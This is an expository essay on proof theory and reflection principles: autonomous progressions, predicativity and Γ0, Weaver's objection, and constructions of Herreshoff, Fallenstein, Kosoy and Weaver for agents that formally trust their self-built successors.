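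One could admit only notations that an accepted theory proves well-founded. This would protect an agent from false induction if the theory is sound, but it would not single out the natural notations, because the test depends on what the theory can prove rather than on what makes a notation natural. PA cannot prove the standard notation for ε0 well-founded, so a test based on PA excludes a notation that everybody regards as natural. A test based on a stronger theory can admit it, but if that theory also proves the twin prime conjecture, the test admits the conjecture's artificial ordering as well.

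Beklemishev has proposed building notations from reflection itself. His terms start from a trivially true sentence, ⊤, and apply the operations "is consistent with EA", "is 1-consistent with EA", "is 2-consistent with EA" and so on. The ordering compares terms roughly by consistency strength. The term Con(⊤) stands for 1 and Con(Con(⊤)) for 2. The term for the 1-consistency of ⊤ stands for ω, and the one for its 2-consistency stands for ω^ω, in agreement with Schmerl's formula. The ordering of all the terms has length ε0. Beklemishev proved it well-founded by matching the terms with the usual expressions in ω. Pakhomov and Walsh prove it directly from their results on reflection.

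If reflection principles are a canonical way to specify PA, then this notation for ε0 comes from PA itself rather than from anyone's choice. Walsh is somewhat sympathetic to this idea, but considers the known results too coarse to distinguish Beklemishev's system from systems that give wrong answers.

What should count as one step is also open to dispute. Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced a "slow" consistency statement for PA. PA is the union of fragments that allow induction only for formulas of limited complexity, and Con(PA) amounts to the consistency of all of them. The slow version asserts the consistency of the x-th fragment only if a certain very fast-growing function has a value at x. The function has a value at every x, but PA cannot prove this. The slow statement is strictly weaker than Con(PA), but PA still cannot prove it.

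Its inventors regard it as natural, but Walsh is not convinced. His dissertation gives some support for using ordinary consistency as the unit. It considers computable operations that strengthen finitely axiomatised theories and respect implication, so that a stronger input never gives a weaker output. If some fixed number of rounds of consistency is always at least as strong as such an operation, then on some theory the operation agrees exactly with a number of rounds of consistency.

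The evidence that standard notations measure something real is thus partly empirical. The theories that mathematicians have developed for their own purposes, from weak arithmetic to strong set theories, are all linearly ordered by consistency strength, while artificial theories are not. Friedman, Rathjen and Weiermann report that people have called this "one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics". Walsh allows that the pattern might be an illusion due to a shortage of examples.

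Designers can use standard notations without a general definition of them. They can accept the usual notation for ε0 because they understand how descending sequences of its expressions behave. This understanding does not depend on any particular sentence they hope to prove, so the circularity objection does not apply. But they still have to judge each larger notation separately, with no agreed standard to check it against.

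A definition of "natural" would give them that standard but probably not restore completeness. If a program could list the natural notations, it could also list everything provable at them, and by Gödel's theorem that list would omit some true Π1 sentence. If the natural notations formed a path through O with a Π¹₁ definition, the theorem of Feferman and Spector would give the same result.

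## The view that every step up must be earned

In 1958 Georg Kreisel proposed that a reasoner start from a theory it accepts and move to the theory at a given notation only after a theory it already accepts has proved the notation well-founded. Logicians call progressions with this restriction autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the ordinals in Turing's and Feferman's completeness theorems as external to the theories. Under Kreisel's rule, the proofs that notations are well-founded come from within the accepted theories, so an agent can move up the progression without an outside source of notations.

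### The rule

PA cannot quantify over sets, so it needs some other way to express well-foundedness. One can add a letter X to its language, standing for an arbitrary set of numbers, and allow X in the induction axioms and the reflection principles. Let I(b) be the formula "if X is progressive along the ordering b, then X contains every point of b". Since no axiom says anything specific about X, a proof of I(b) is valid for every set of numbers. For uniform reflection over PA, the rule is then:

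- The agent accepts the notation 0, with T(0) = PA.
- If the agent accepts a, and T(a) proves I(b), then it accepts b.
- It accepts nothing else.

The agent may act on the theorems of any T(a) whose notation it has accepted.

The rule never leads from a sound theory to an unsound one. PA is sound whichever set X stands for. If T(a) is sound in this sense and proves I(b), then b is well-founded, so T(b) is sound too. The rule would therefore have prevented the accident with the twin prime ordering, because an agent that could prove this ordering well-founded would already have a proof of the conjecture. The progression loses completeness for the same reason, since no artificial notation can give the agent an answer that it has not already worked out.

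An autonomous notation can still be artificial. In Franzén's example from the consistency progression, for any α below ε0 there is an autonomous notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves that stage α on the standard notations is consistent. The agent can reach it by first climbing the standard notations to stage α + 1, which proves that stage α is consistent. It can then use this fact to verify the notation that Turing's construction makes from the statement, but by then it has already proved the statement. Franzén concludes that autonomous notations are no use for measuring the strength of theories. He thinks they are still relevant to mathematical knowledge, where it matters only that we can argue that our implicit or potential knowledge includes the theorems proved at every autonomous notation.

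The rule is not a theorem of the theories it connects. PA easily proves that a one-point ordering is well-founded, and the rule then lets the agent move to PA + RFN(PA). But PA does not prove RFN(PA), so the agent makes this move only because its designers built in the rule.

### How far uniform reflection can climb

On the standard notations, stage α proves induction up to each ordinal below ε_α. The agent can therefore proceed in rounds, using all the stages it has accepted so far to prove longer orderings well-founded. Let s₀ = ε₀ and s_(n+1) = ε_(s_n) for each n.

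| Round | Stages accepted | Induction proved up to every ordinal below |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | s₀ |
| 1 | all below s₀ | s₁ |
| 2 | all below s₁ | s₂ |
| 3 | all below s₂ | s₃ |

Let κ be the first ordinal above every sₙ. It is also the first ordinal α for which ε_α = α. Any accepted stage lies below some sₙ, so it proves induction only up to ordinals below sₙ₊₁. Since sₙ₊₁ is below κ, no accepted stage proves I(κ), so the accepted stages never reach κ.

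A clever choice of notation does not raise this limit for Π¹₁ reflection over ACA₀, because Pakhomov and Walsh proved that the proof-theoretic ordinal there does not depend on the notation.

A stronger reflection principle makes the autonomous climb faster but leaves its limit, κ, unchanged. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) deals with reflection for Π¹₂ sentences, which have the form "for every set X there is a set Y such that…". Over ACA₀, β rounds of this reflection advance the provable well-orderings by ω^β solutions of the equation ω^α = α, while β rounds of the weaker principle advance them by β solutions. This is a large gain early on, but when β is itself a solution, ω^β equals β and the two principles advance equally far.

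### Ramified analysis and Γ0

Kreisel designed the rule to make two older ideas about acceptable mathematics precise. The first, finitism, avoids completed infinite totalities, and Kreisel found that its limit is ε0. The second, predicativity, became the better-known case.

Feferman's *Predicativity* traces the idea to Bertrand Russell and Henri Poincaré, who were looking for the source of the paradoxes of set theory. They blamed definitions that pick out an object by referring to a totality that contains it. A predicativist who accepts the natural numbers as given therefore builds up sets of numbers in levels. Definitions of sets at the bottom level quantify only over numbers. Definitions at the next level may also quantify over the sets at the bottom level, and so on into the transfinite. Ramified analysis is the family of theories that describe these levels.

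Kreisel proposed that a predicativist may use α levels once a theory with fewer levels has proved that some ordering of length α is well-founded. Feferman explains that a proof about sets at the bottom level is enough, although proving well-foundedness seems to require a claim about all sets of numbers, which a predicativist cannot make. The axioms for bottom-level sets also hold of the larger collections at higher levels, so the predicativist can repeat the proof at each new level they accept.

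Feferman in 1964 and Kurt Schütte in 1965 independently calculated where this process ends. The limit is an ordinal called Γ0 (gamma-nought). To describe it they used a hierarchy of functions that Oswald Veblen had introduced in 1908:

- φ₀(β) is ω^β.
- φ₁ lists the solutions of ω^β = β, so φ₁(0) is ε0 and φ₁(1) is ε1.
- φ₂ lists the solutions of ε_β = β, so φ₂(0) is κ, the limit for uniform reflection over PA.
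- Each later function lists the fixed points of the one before it. At a limit stage, the function lists the ordinals that are values of all the earlier functions.

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy equates φ₂(0) with ε_(ε0) in one of its theorems, but by its own definition φ₂(0) is much larger.)

The index of φ counts how many times one has taken fixed points. Γ0 is the first ordinal α for which φ_α(0) = α. To reach Γ0 by taking fixed points, one would have to take them Γ0 times, and so would already need Γ0 as an index. Γ0 is also the smallest ordinal with no name built from 0, addition and the functions φ.

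In ramified analysis, ω^α levels allow proofs of well-foundedness up to φ_α(0). Since ω^ε0 = ε0, ε0 levels lead to φ_(ε0)(0). That many levels lead to φ_(φ_(ε0)(0))(0), and so on. The first ordinal beyond the whole sequence is Γ0.

Ramified analysis gets further than uniform reflection over PA because each level adds new concepts, namely sets that the earlier levels could not define. With these sets, the theory can prove much longer orderings well-founded. Merely adding variables for sets would not have this effect. Frittaion shows that for a wide range of theories about numbers and sets, a round of uniform reflection still amounts to induction up to ε0 for formulas of matching complexity.

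Most working mathematics lies far below Γ0. Feferman reports that known theorems with a predicative proof usually have one in a system that proves no more arithmetic than PA, and he conjectures that such systems cover all the analysis used in science. But Harvey Friedman found simple Π2 sentences, consequences of Joseph Kruskal's theorem about finite trees, that are unprovable even in a theory whose ordinal is Γ0. Each of these sentences says that a certain search ends for every input. An agent confined to predicative proofs could not prove this, so it could never approve a program that relies on the search always ending.

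### Weaver's objection

In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005), Nik Weaver argues that no coherent philosophical position accepts every ordinal below Γ0 but not Γ0 itself. If we can show that a rational person would accept each statement in some collection, that person should be able to see this too, and could then accept the whole collection and assert, for instance, that it is consistent.

The climb to κ is a convenient test case because the missing step is one application of uniform reflection. Let K be the theory consisting of everything provable at the accepted stages.

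1. K proves I(s₀), because stage 1 proves induction up to ε0.
2. If K proves I(sₙ), the agent accepts sₙ and then sₙ + 1. The theory at sₙ + 1 proves induction up to ε_(sₙ), which is sₙ₊₁. So K proves I(sₙ₊₁).
3. PA can check both of these steps, so it proves by ordinary induction that K proves I(sₙ) for every n.
4. With RFN(K), it follows that I(sₙ) holds for every n. Every ordinal below κ lies below some sₙ, so I(κ) holds.

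The agent can carry out the first three steps. It stops at κ only because it is not entitled to conclude that everything its own rule leads it to accept is true.

Weaver makes the same observation about Γ0. The proof that leads from one ordinal in the sequence to the next is essentially the same every time, and the predicativist is supposed to understand induction on the natural numbers. Kreisel's rule lets the reasoner use the theorems at a notation after proving it well-founded. Weaver contrasts this rule with the general principle that, for every notation, if it is well-founded, then all the theorems at it are true. With this principle, one can prove that Γ0 is well-founded. Defenders of the limit must therefore explain how someone can recognise that every application of the rule is valid without recognising that the principle is true.

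He also argues that the rule assumes too much. A predicative proof that an ordering is well-founded establishes induction for sets. But concluding that the theory at the top of the ordering is sound requires induction for the property "the theory at this point proves only truths", which the language of these theories cannot express. So either the predicativist is not entitled to the rule, or some further insight justifies it, in which case the same insight should justify the principle.

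### Replies to Weaver

Kreisel had already replied to a form of the objection. He argued that each extension is predicative once someone has proved its ordering well-founded, but that the general principle refers to predicative proof, which is not a concept of predicative mathematics. Weaver answers that every application of the rule depends on the same concept, and that by parallel reasoning a predicativist could accept particular inferences from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B" but never the general rule that such inferences are valid.

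Kreisel later suggested, as Weaver reconstructs it, that the proofs far along the sequence use sets that do not yet exist at the earlier stages, so nobody can survey the sequence as a whole. This would explain why the predicativist stops at Γ0, but it would also require the predicativist to stop much sooner. To get from the finite levels of sets to level ω, one must see that each level leads to the next and conclude that all the finite levels exist, which also involves reasoning about sets that are not yet available.

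In his last attempt, Kreisel suggests that it may not be enough for a new level's ordering to be well-founded, and that the reasoner may need a particular derivation showing this to be entitled to the level. In that case, no general statement about well-founded orderings could replace the derivation. Weaver points out that Kreisel conjectured this and never worked it out. If somebody found a uniform method for turning such derivations into proofs of soundness, the predicativist could reflect on the method and obtain the principle after all.

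Feferman came to agree that a description of what a reasoner accepts should not include ordinals unless the reasoner's basic concepts already do. His alternative, unfolding, starts from a system of axioms and determines which operations and predicates someone who accepts the system ought to accept. In 2000, he and Thomas Strahm showed that unfolding only the operations of a basic arithmetic gives the strength of PA, while unfolding its predicates as well gives the strength of ramified analysis below Γ0. The agreement suggests that Γ0 is not an accident of Kreisel's rule. But it does not resolve Weaver's objection, which he also applies to the unfolded system. He argues that someone who saw that everything in that system was correct could go further.

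Feferman did defend the limit directly for another of his systems without ordinals, in which the reasoner keeps introducing new symbols. He argued that judging the whole system correct would require understanding all the symbols at once, and they are never all available at any one stage. Weaver replies that one need only trust the procedure that introduces them. He grants that someone might accept each new symbol by intuition while being unable to reason about the procedure in general, but argues that other rules of the system require this kind of general reasoning.

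Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reply that an agent may never know the limit of what it will accept. This is plausible for an agent that finds its notations one at a time, some of them by methods it has yet to discover, because it could not write down in advance the ordinal at which it will stop. But an agent that can read its own code can describe the limit without calculating the ordinal, as "everything that this program will ever accept". It can then state that all of this is true, but it has no proof, so the reply works only if "know" means "be able to prove sound".

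Weaver's argument is persuasive against someone who follows the rule because they understand why it works. I see no reason in the replies above for such a person to stop exactly at κ or Γ0.

By contrast, an agent that acts only on proofs applies the rule because its program contains it, and nothing in the program requires the agent to adopt the principle as well. Its designers chose the rule because they believed it was safe, and that belief gives them good reason to add RFN(K) themselves.

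### Why a programmed climber is a single theory

Adding RFN(K) takes the agent past κ, but only to another limit. Every programmed method of climbing has such a limit. Let P be any program that accepts sentences of arithmetic over unlimited time. It may use Kreisel's rule, invent notations, look for analogies or change its methods as it learns. Let K now be the theory whose axioms are those of PA and all the sentences that P ever accepts.

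1. A second program can run P and list these axioms, so Gödel's theorems apply to K.
2. If K is sound, it is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it does not prove Con(K).
3. RFN(K) implies Con(K). So K does not prove RFN(K), which means that K does not trust itself.

How ingenious P is affects which theory K is, but the argument doesn't depend on it. An agent may appear to move through a long series of theories, each stronger than the last, but everything it will ever prove belongs to one theory, fixed when somebody wrote the program.

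This means that a chain of agents can't be made endless by giving the agent at stage 0 the climbing rule, so that it can climb back to a high stage and start another descent. An agent with PA and the climbing rule will act on anything that K proves, so its builder must trust K and not just PA. If the builder has only the same rule, its own theory is also K, and an agent whose theory is K does not trust K. The builder can approve a successor without the rule, or one that may climb only to a lower limit, but in either case the chain is descending again.

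The argument depends on two assumptions. P must run without outside input, because a program that receives sentences from mathematicians does not alone determine what it accepts. P must also never withdraw a sentence. A program that accepts every Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample will eventually keep all the true ones and discard all the false ones, which no sound theory with listable axioms can match. But the program can never determine which of the sentences it currently accepts will survive, so an agent that acted on them would sometimes act on falsehoods.

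### Lucas, Good and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. He said that for any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic, a person can construct a sentence that the machine cannot prove but the person can see is true. The statistician I. J. Good replied later in the 1960s that a machine can also add such sentences as axioms, and can continue into the transfinite. The contest then depends on who can name larger ordinals, and Good saw no reason to think that people can do this without limit.

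Lucas is right that Gödel's theorem still applies to any machine of Good's kind. Whatever method of naming ordinals its programmers give it, the machine is still a single theory K, and if K is consistent, it does not prove Con(K). But K itself proves that if K is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, so a person goes beyond K only if they can establish that K is consistent.

Recognising that a theory is consistent is sometimes easy, as it is for most people with PA, but it can be as hard as an open problem. The theory PA*, whose axioms include 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is false, is consistent exactly when the conjecture is true. To outdo a machine that reasons in PA* by asserting Con(PA*), a person must first settle the conjecture. To outdo every consistent machine this way, a person would have to recognise that each machine's theory is consistent, and nobody has shown that people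 can. The completeness theorems do not help, since recognising the right notation would take the same knowledge.

Lucas answered the demand for a proof of consistency by arguing that anyone who offers a machine as a model of his mind must claim that it is consistent, since otherwise it would be a poor model. Lucas can then use that claim himself. This has some force against an opponent who makes the claim. But the machine could use it too if somebody added it to the axioms. That would be a different machine, as Lucas says, but a person who accepts a new premise on someone else's word has also gained something they did not work out alone.

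In books of 1989 and 1994, the physicist Roger Penrose defended the more careful conclusion that mathematicians do not find truths by following an algorithm they can know to be sound. The argument about programmed climbers supports him. If K contained everything mathematicians could ever establish, and they could establish that K is sound, then K would prove its own consistency. But they might be following a sound algorithm that is too complicated for them to verify, or one that sometimes goes wrong. Penrose considers both possibilities implausible, because mathematicians rely on principles they can see to be correct and can find their own mistakes. His opponents need only say that people can check many of the principles they use without being able to check the whole process that produces new ones.

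Certainty about one's own soundness also causes trouble for people as well as machines. Someone who is sure they will accept only truths runs into a contradiction with the sentence "I will never accept this sentence". If they accepted it, it would be false, so they conclude that they will never accept it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so they have now accepted it. A person who avoids the contradiction by giving up this certainty is in the same position as the sound program, which cannot prove that everything it will accept is true.

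## The view that chains can do without ordinals

Every chain of agents so far has ended because each handover lowers an ordinal, and ordinals cannot decrease forever. But Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not involve ordinals. They prevent a theory from trusting itself or anything stronger, but they seem to allow an infinite sequence of theories in which each trusts the next, weaker one. Several researchers have tried to build such a sequence, or to find a single theory that every agent in the chain can use.

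### The naive descent

Number the theories in the order in which the agents use them. The first agent reasons in T₀, its successor in T₁, and so on, and each theory trusts the next:

Tₙ = PA + RFN(Tₙ₊₁)

This definition has no bottom stage to start from, but self-reference can supply theories that satisfy it, just as it supplies a sentence that refers to its own provability. All these theories are inconsistent, and the proof uses only the part of trust that concerns consistency. Let θ be the sentence "for every n, Tₙ is inconsistent".

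1. Suppose PA proves θ.
2. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so it also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.
4. Hence every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is what θ claims.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves θ, then θ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves θ. Since PA proves only truths, θ is true.

Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, presents a more general result by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein. They treat a circular definition as a system of equations whose unknowns are theories, and show that any two solutions have the same theorems. One solution of the naive equations has every Tₙ prove everything. Reflection for such a theory implies every sentence, so PA plus this reflection also proves everything. Since any other solution has the same theorems, every theory in the naive descent is inconsistent.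 Löb's theorem also follows from this uniqueness. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", one can list this sentence among T's axioms, and T + φ then satisfies the same equation as T. So T and T + φ have the same theorems, and T proves φ.

### Herreshoff's condition

Marcello Herreshoff's repair makes the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Tₙ now consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

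ψ(n) → for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

For any particular n, PA can decide whether n codes such a proof. If ZF is consistent, no n does, so PA proves each ψ(n), and each Tₙ still proves every instance of uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove "ψ(n) for every n", because that statement is Con(ZF). Line 3 of the argument above therefore fails inside PA.

A comment under *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a post about a related construction, credits Jacob Hilton with the proof that the theories are consistent. It begins inside ZF and supposes that ZF is inconsistent:

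1. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF. PA refutes ψ(n), so the extra axioms of Tₙ add nothing, and Tₙ is equivalent to PA.
2. Then Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA + RFN(PA), Tₙ₋₂ to the next finite stage of the ordinary progression, and so on up to T₀.
3. ZF proves that all the finite stages are consistent. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent.

Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZF would prove that T₀ is inconsistent, and so, by line 3, would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too, and so are the later theories, since T₀ proves everything they prove.

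The drawback is that every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let θ now be the sentence "every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves θ. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent. If ψ(n) holds, the inconsistency of ZF follows in Tₙ from the reflection axiom. If ψ(n) fails, n itself codes a contradiction. Either way Tₙ proves ZF inconsistent, so θ holds. By Löb's theorem, again, PA proves θ without the supposition.

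In effect, each agent believes that it is in an ordinary finite tower whose height it does not know. It thinks that some later agent's index codes a contradiction in ZF, and that this agent will have only PA. Each agent checks that its own index does not code a contradiction, then passes the false belief on to its successor.

How much harm this does depends on the agent's goal. A consistent theory that contains PA proves no false Π1 sentence, so an agent can safely use Herreshoff's theories if its goal is that something never happens. They are unsafe if its goal is for an alarm to sound at some time, because the agent can then prove that it is good enough to run a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and sounds the alarm on finding one. If ZF is consistent, that alarm never sounds.

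*Waterfall Truth Predicates* applies Herreshoff's condition to truth instead of provability. Tarski's theorem prevents a language from defining its own truth, so the post uses an infinite series of languages, each with a truth predicate for the later ones. Without the condition, this seems to reproduce the naive descent. With the condition, the resulting theory still proves falsehoods, as a paradox due to Stephen Yablo shows. Take an infinite list of sentences, each of which states that all later ones are untrue. If one of them were true, the next would be untrue, yet what the next one states would also hold. The theory can therefore refute each sentence in the list, but if they are all untrue, then each is true.

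### Passing on consistency alone

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a version without false theorems, worked out with Paul Christiano. It was one of seven results that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released after a workshop that December, according to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). Each theory has a single axiom beyond PA:

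Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁))

Here ψ(n) refers to ZFC, which makes no difference to the argument. Hilton's proof still works with consistency statements in place of reflection. Soundness then follows, because the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ makes the extra axiom of Tₙ true, and the other axioms of Tₙ are those of PA.

Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and consistency guarantees the truth of Π1 theorems. The agent at Tₙ can therefore approve a successor at Tₙ₊₁ if b → G is always Π1. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a suitable goal, provided the world is computable. A bounded calculation must also be able to check the description of the action b.

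The reference to ZFC is not essential, because ψ(n) can instead be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T₀". If T₀ were inconsistent, there would be a smallest n coding such a proof. Tₙ would then be equivalent to PA, and T₀ would be the nth finite stage of the consistency progression, which is consistent, contradicting the assumption. So the designers need only accept those finite stages, which is a much smaller commitment than accepting set theory.

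Every successor is still strictly weaker than its builder. Tₙ proves the extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁, because that axiom is Π1, and it also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. But the loss is slight when measured by ordinals. Fallenstein points out that the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals can never rise along the sequence and cannot fall forever, so they eventually stay the same. He conjectures that they all equal PA's. This is true of the ordinal that measures provable well-orderings, because adding true arithmetical axioms does not change it, as noted in the discussion of reflection ranks.

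The index still has to grow, so these theories improve on a countdown only if later agents can acquire more memory. If they can, nobody ever has to set a limit in advance.

Π1 goals include more than the avoidance of disasters. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to an agent that wants a high total reward over an infinite future, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After four steps, the remaining weights add up to 1/16, so a plan that has earned 0.3 by then can earn at most 0.3625 in total. If the default policy has already earned 0.4, the plan is worse. Whenever a plan is worse than the default, some finite calculation of this kind can show it. So "this plan is at least as good as the default" is a Π1 sentence, provided that the rewards and weights are computable fractions and their total weight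 is a known fraction. An agent at Tₙ can then trust a successor at Tₙ₊₁ about such comparisons, and the rewrites can continue indefinitely.

The construction does not provide this trust for Σ1 or Π2 sentences. An agent at Tₙ may prove that a particular search ends, and its proof will be correct, but it has no general reason to believe its successor's proofs that searches end.

### One theory for every agent

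Fallenstein's other idea does without the sequence of theories. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* introduced it in 2012 with a game. Professor Quirrell, a character from fan fiction, shows the player a program, and the player may take the winnings, double the score or self-destruct. If the player doubles, that program makes the choice in the next round, when Quirrell shows it another program. The player should therefore accept only programs that never self-destruct and that accept only programs with the same property.

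Fallenstein wanted a program that would accept copies and variants of itself by general reasoning, without simulating them. A program that reasons at a stage of the ordinary progression would not accept them this way. The proof in the first post contained a mistake, which Fallenstein flagged at the top of the post before posting a new attempt. The version below follows the later form that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used.

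Add to the language of PA a constant κ, which stands for some natural number that the axioms leave unspecified. The theory T_κ consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

if κ > 0, then for every x, if T_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1).

The theory T_κ refers to its own proofs, but from the fact that it proves φ(κ), it can infer only φ(κ − 1). Setting φ to 0 = 1 gives "if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent". This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because T_κ cannot prove that κ is greater than 0.

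Induction shows that all theorems of T_κ are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the extra axioms hold trivially. Suppose that all the theorems are true when κ is k. When κ is k + 1, the extra axioms amount to "if T_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, k)". These are true by the supposition, and so is everything that follows from them.

Call a program safe for n steps if no line of at most n programs that starts with it, each accepting the next, leads to self-destruction. The player doubles the score if it finds a proof in T_κ that the program on offer is safe for κ steps, and otherwise takes the winnings. T_κ proves that this player is itself safe for κ steps:

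1. If the player accepts a program p, then T_κ proves that p is safe for κ steps.
2. If κ > 0, it follows that p is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. The player never self-destructs, and everything it accepts is safe for κ − 1 steps. So the player is safe for κ steps.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.

So the player accepts a copy of itself, and also a variant that searches through more proofs, since the argument does not depend on how many proofs it searches. Someone reasoning from outside can also conclude that the player is safe for any number of steps, because the theorem "this player is safe for κ steps" is true for every value of κ. The same reasoning applies to an agent that acts in the world and tries to avoid a disaster, with one time step for each handover.

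Fallenstein called the idea parametric polymorphism, after the feature of programming languages that lets one piece of code handle many types of data. T_κ behaves like a tower of theories at once. All the agents use the same theory, so none is weaker than its builder or has to store an index.

Every theorem of T_κ that does not mention κ is already a theorem of PA, because substituting 0 for κ turns any proof in T_κ into a proof in PA. Assuming κ > 0, however, T_κ proves uniform reflection for PA, and assuming κ > 1, it proves uniform reflection for the next stage. An agent that has to prove safety for κ steps may assume κ > 0, because the case κ = 0 is trivial. It may also assume κ > 10 if it can check the first ten steps directly. So it can use Goodstein's theorem when it plans, even though T_κ does not prove it without an assumption about κ.

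### What the agent believes about the time after κ

An agent of this kind regards κ as a definite finite number. It can rely on its successor's theorems only for κ − 1, and on the next successor's only for κ − 2. Once the count reaches 0, the axioms provide no reason to think the theory is even consistent. As far as the agent can prove, its descendants might do anything after κ steps.

In a 2014 discussion of the method, Nate Soares explained why this does not make the agent reckless. The agent's goal covers only the first κ steps, so it does not care what happens later, but it never learns the value of κ. If a plan causes a disaster at step 1,000, then "this plan is safe for κ steps" is false for κ = 1,000, and T_κ cannot prove it. The agent therefore has to protect every actual step, although it believes that it has to protect only finitely many.

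The goal has to divide into time steps. "No disaster within κ steps" fits the argument because it holds trivially for κ = 0 and becomes harder to satisfy as κ grows. "The ship arrives within κ steps" fails for κ = 0, so no agent could prove it.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wanted agents that could prove bounds on their expected utility. If utility counted only up to step κ, an agent could prove very little about it, because κ might be 0. Kosoy's version drops κ as a time limit and lets the agent consult an oracle that answers questions of the form "is κ greater than n?" The oracle always answers yes, but the agent doesn't know this. The agent performs b if T_κ proves "if κ > n, then b → G" for some n about which the oracle has answered yes.

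These agents still have a false expectation. They believe that κ is finite, so they think that some later agent will receive the answer no and will be unable to approve an equal successor. In May 2014 Kosoy tried to remove this belief by letting κ range over the notations for a computable ordinal. The more an agent is to know about the line of its successors, the larger κ has to be:

| What the first agent should know | Requirement on κ |
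|---|---|
| The line has no finite limit | at least ω |
| The next agent will know this | at least ω + 1 |
| All later agents will know this | at least ω·2 |
| All later agents will know that all later agents know it | at least ω·3 |

Soares objected that ordinals are well-founded, so the agent would still expect the chain to be finite, though of no fixed length. Kosoy replied that the construction has no descending sequence of ordinals, because each successor's oracle answers a slightly shifted question. Soares also asked what the oracle was in logical terms. He said that if it was a formula the parent could prove for each n but not for all n, Kosoy had reinvented Herreshoff's construction.

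Kosoy later found that the ordinal version does not work. In the finite version, the successor proves a statement about κ + 1, and the axioms let the parent substitute κ − 1 for κ, which gives the statement about κ that the parent needs. This requires κ to have a predecessor, and a limit ordinal has none. If κ is ω, the parent can substitute any finite number i, but this only gives statements about i + 1, which is still finite. Kosoy acknowledged the error in a note at the top of the post and left the text in place for the sake of the discussion. The agent at stage ω of the ordinary hierarchy faces a similar difficulty.

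The finite version with the oracle survived. Kosoy came to see it as closer to Herreshoff's construction than to Fallenstein's, since its agents lose no strength but may postpone a task forever. To prevent this, Kosoy would allow only goals whose failure always shows at some finite time, which again excludes goals of the form "this happens eventually". The advantage over Herreshoff's construction is that nobody has to choose an arbitrary unprovable sentence such as Con(ZF).

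### Changing what the agent has to prove

Another way to avoid the ordinals is to let the agent act on something weaker than a proof of b → G. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) replies to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with a system that can affirm the reliability of its own theorems. It affirms that they are *assertible*, meaning that someone could have a perfect rational justification for asserting them, but not that they are true.

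Weaver writes □A for "A is assertible". The axioms allow the step from A to □A but not the step back from □A to A, and the logic is intuitionistic. These restrictions keep self-reference from producing a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible by the first step, which contradicts L. The system therefore proves ¬L. If it also allowed the step from □L to L, it could then prove that L is not assertible, which is L itself, and it would be inconsistent.

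Weaver starts with a sound arithmetical theory S and adds these axioms, plus one stating that all the main axioms are assertible. The enlarged system proves, in a single sentence, that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. If A is a false sentence of arithmetic, the system doesn't prove A, with or without any number of boxes in front. The designers can therefore let an agent act on □A or □□A whenever it may act on A.

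This solves some puzzles that Löb's theorem creates. Suppose an agent may act once it has established A, and it learns that an assistant using the same system has proved A. An ordinary agent would have to check the assistant's proof line by line, but Weaver's agent concludes □A and acts. It does the same if it knows only that A is either true or provable, since both cases lead to □A. If it knows that A(n) is provable for every n, it can conclude that "A(n) for every n" is assertible.

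Counting becomes necessary again when the chain of agents is long. Each time an agent relies on another's theorem, its conclusion gains a box. If the successor may act on conclusions with any number of boxes, the parent knows that the successor's conclusion has some number of them. But the parent may act only on conclusions with a definite number, and Weaver's axioms do not supply one. If the successor may use at most ten boxes, the parent can name a number, but that number must be larger than ten. Kosoy similarly observed that agents in this system also expect the chain to be effectively finite.

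A simpler device is a program that recognises its own code and accepts exact or provably equivalent copies. The discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* includes several such programs, and they do well in Quirrell's game. Yudkowsky objected there that they treat self-modification as a special case, so the agent could not use the same reasoning about a copy it built from transistors in the outside world. He also wanted the parent to trust a successor with a faster processor and more memory, whose actions it could not work out in advance. He called this requirement the Vingean principle. A parent that had to check each of its successor's possible situations and actions could only build a much smaller successor.

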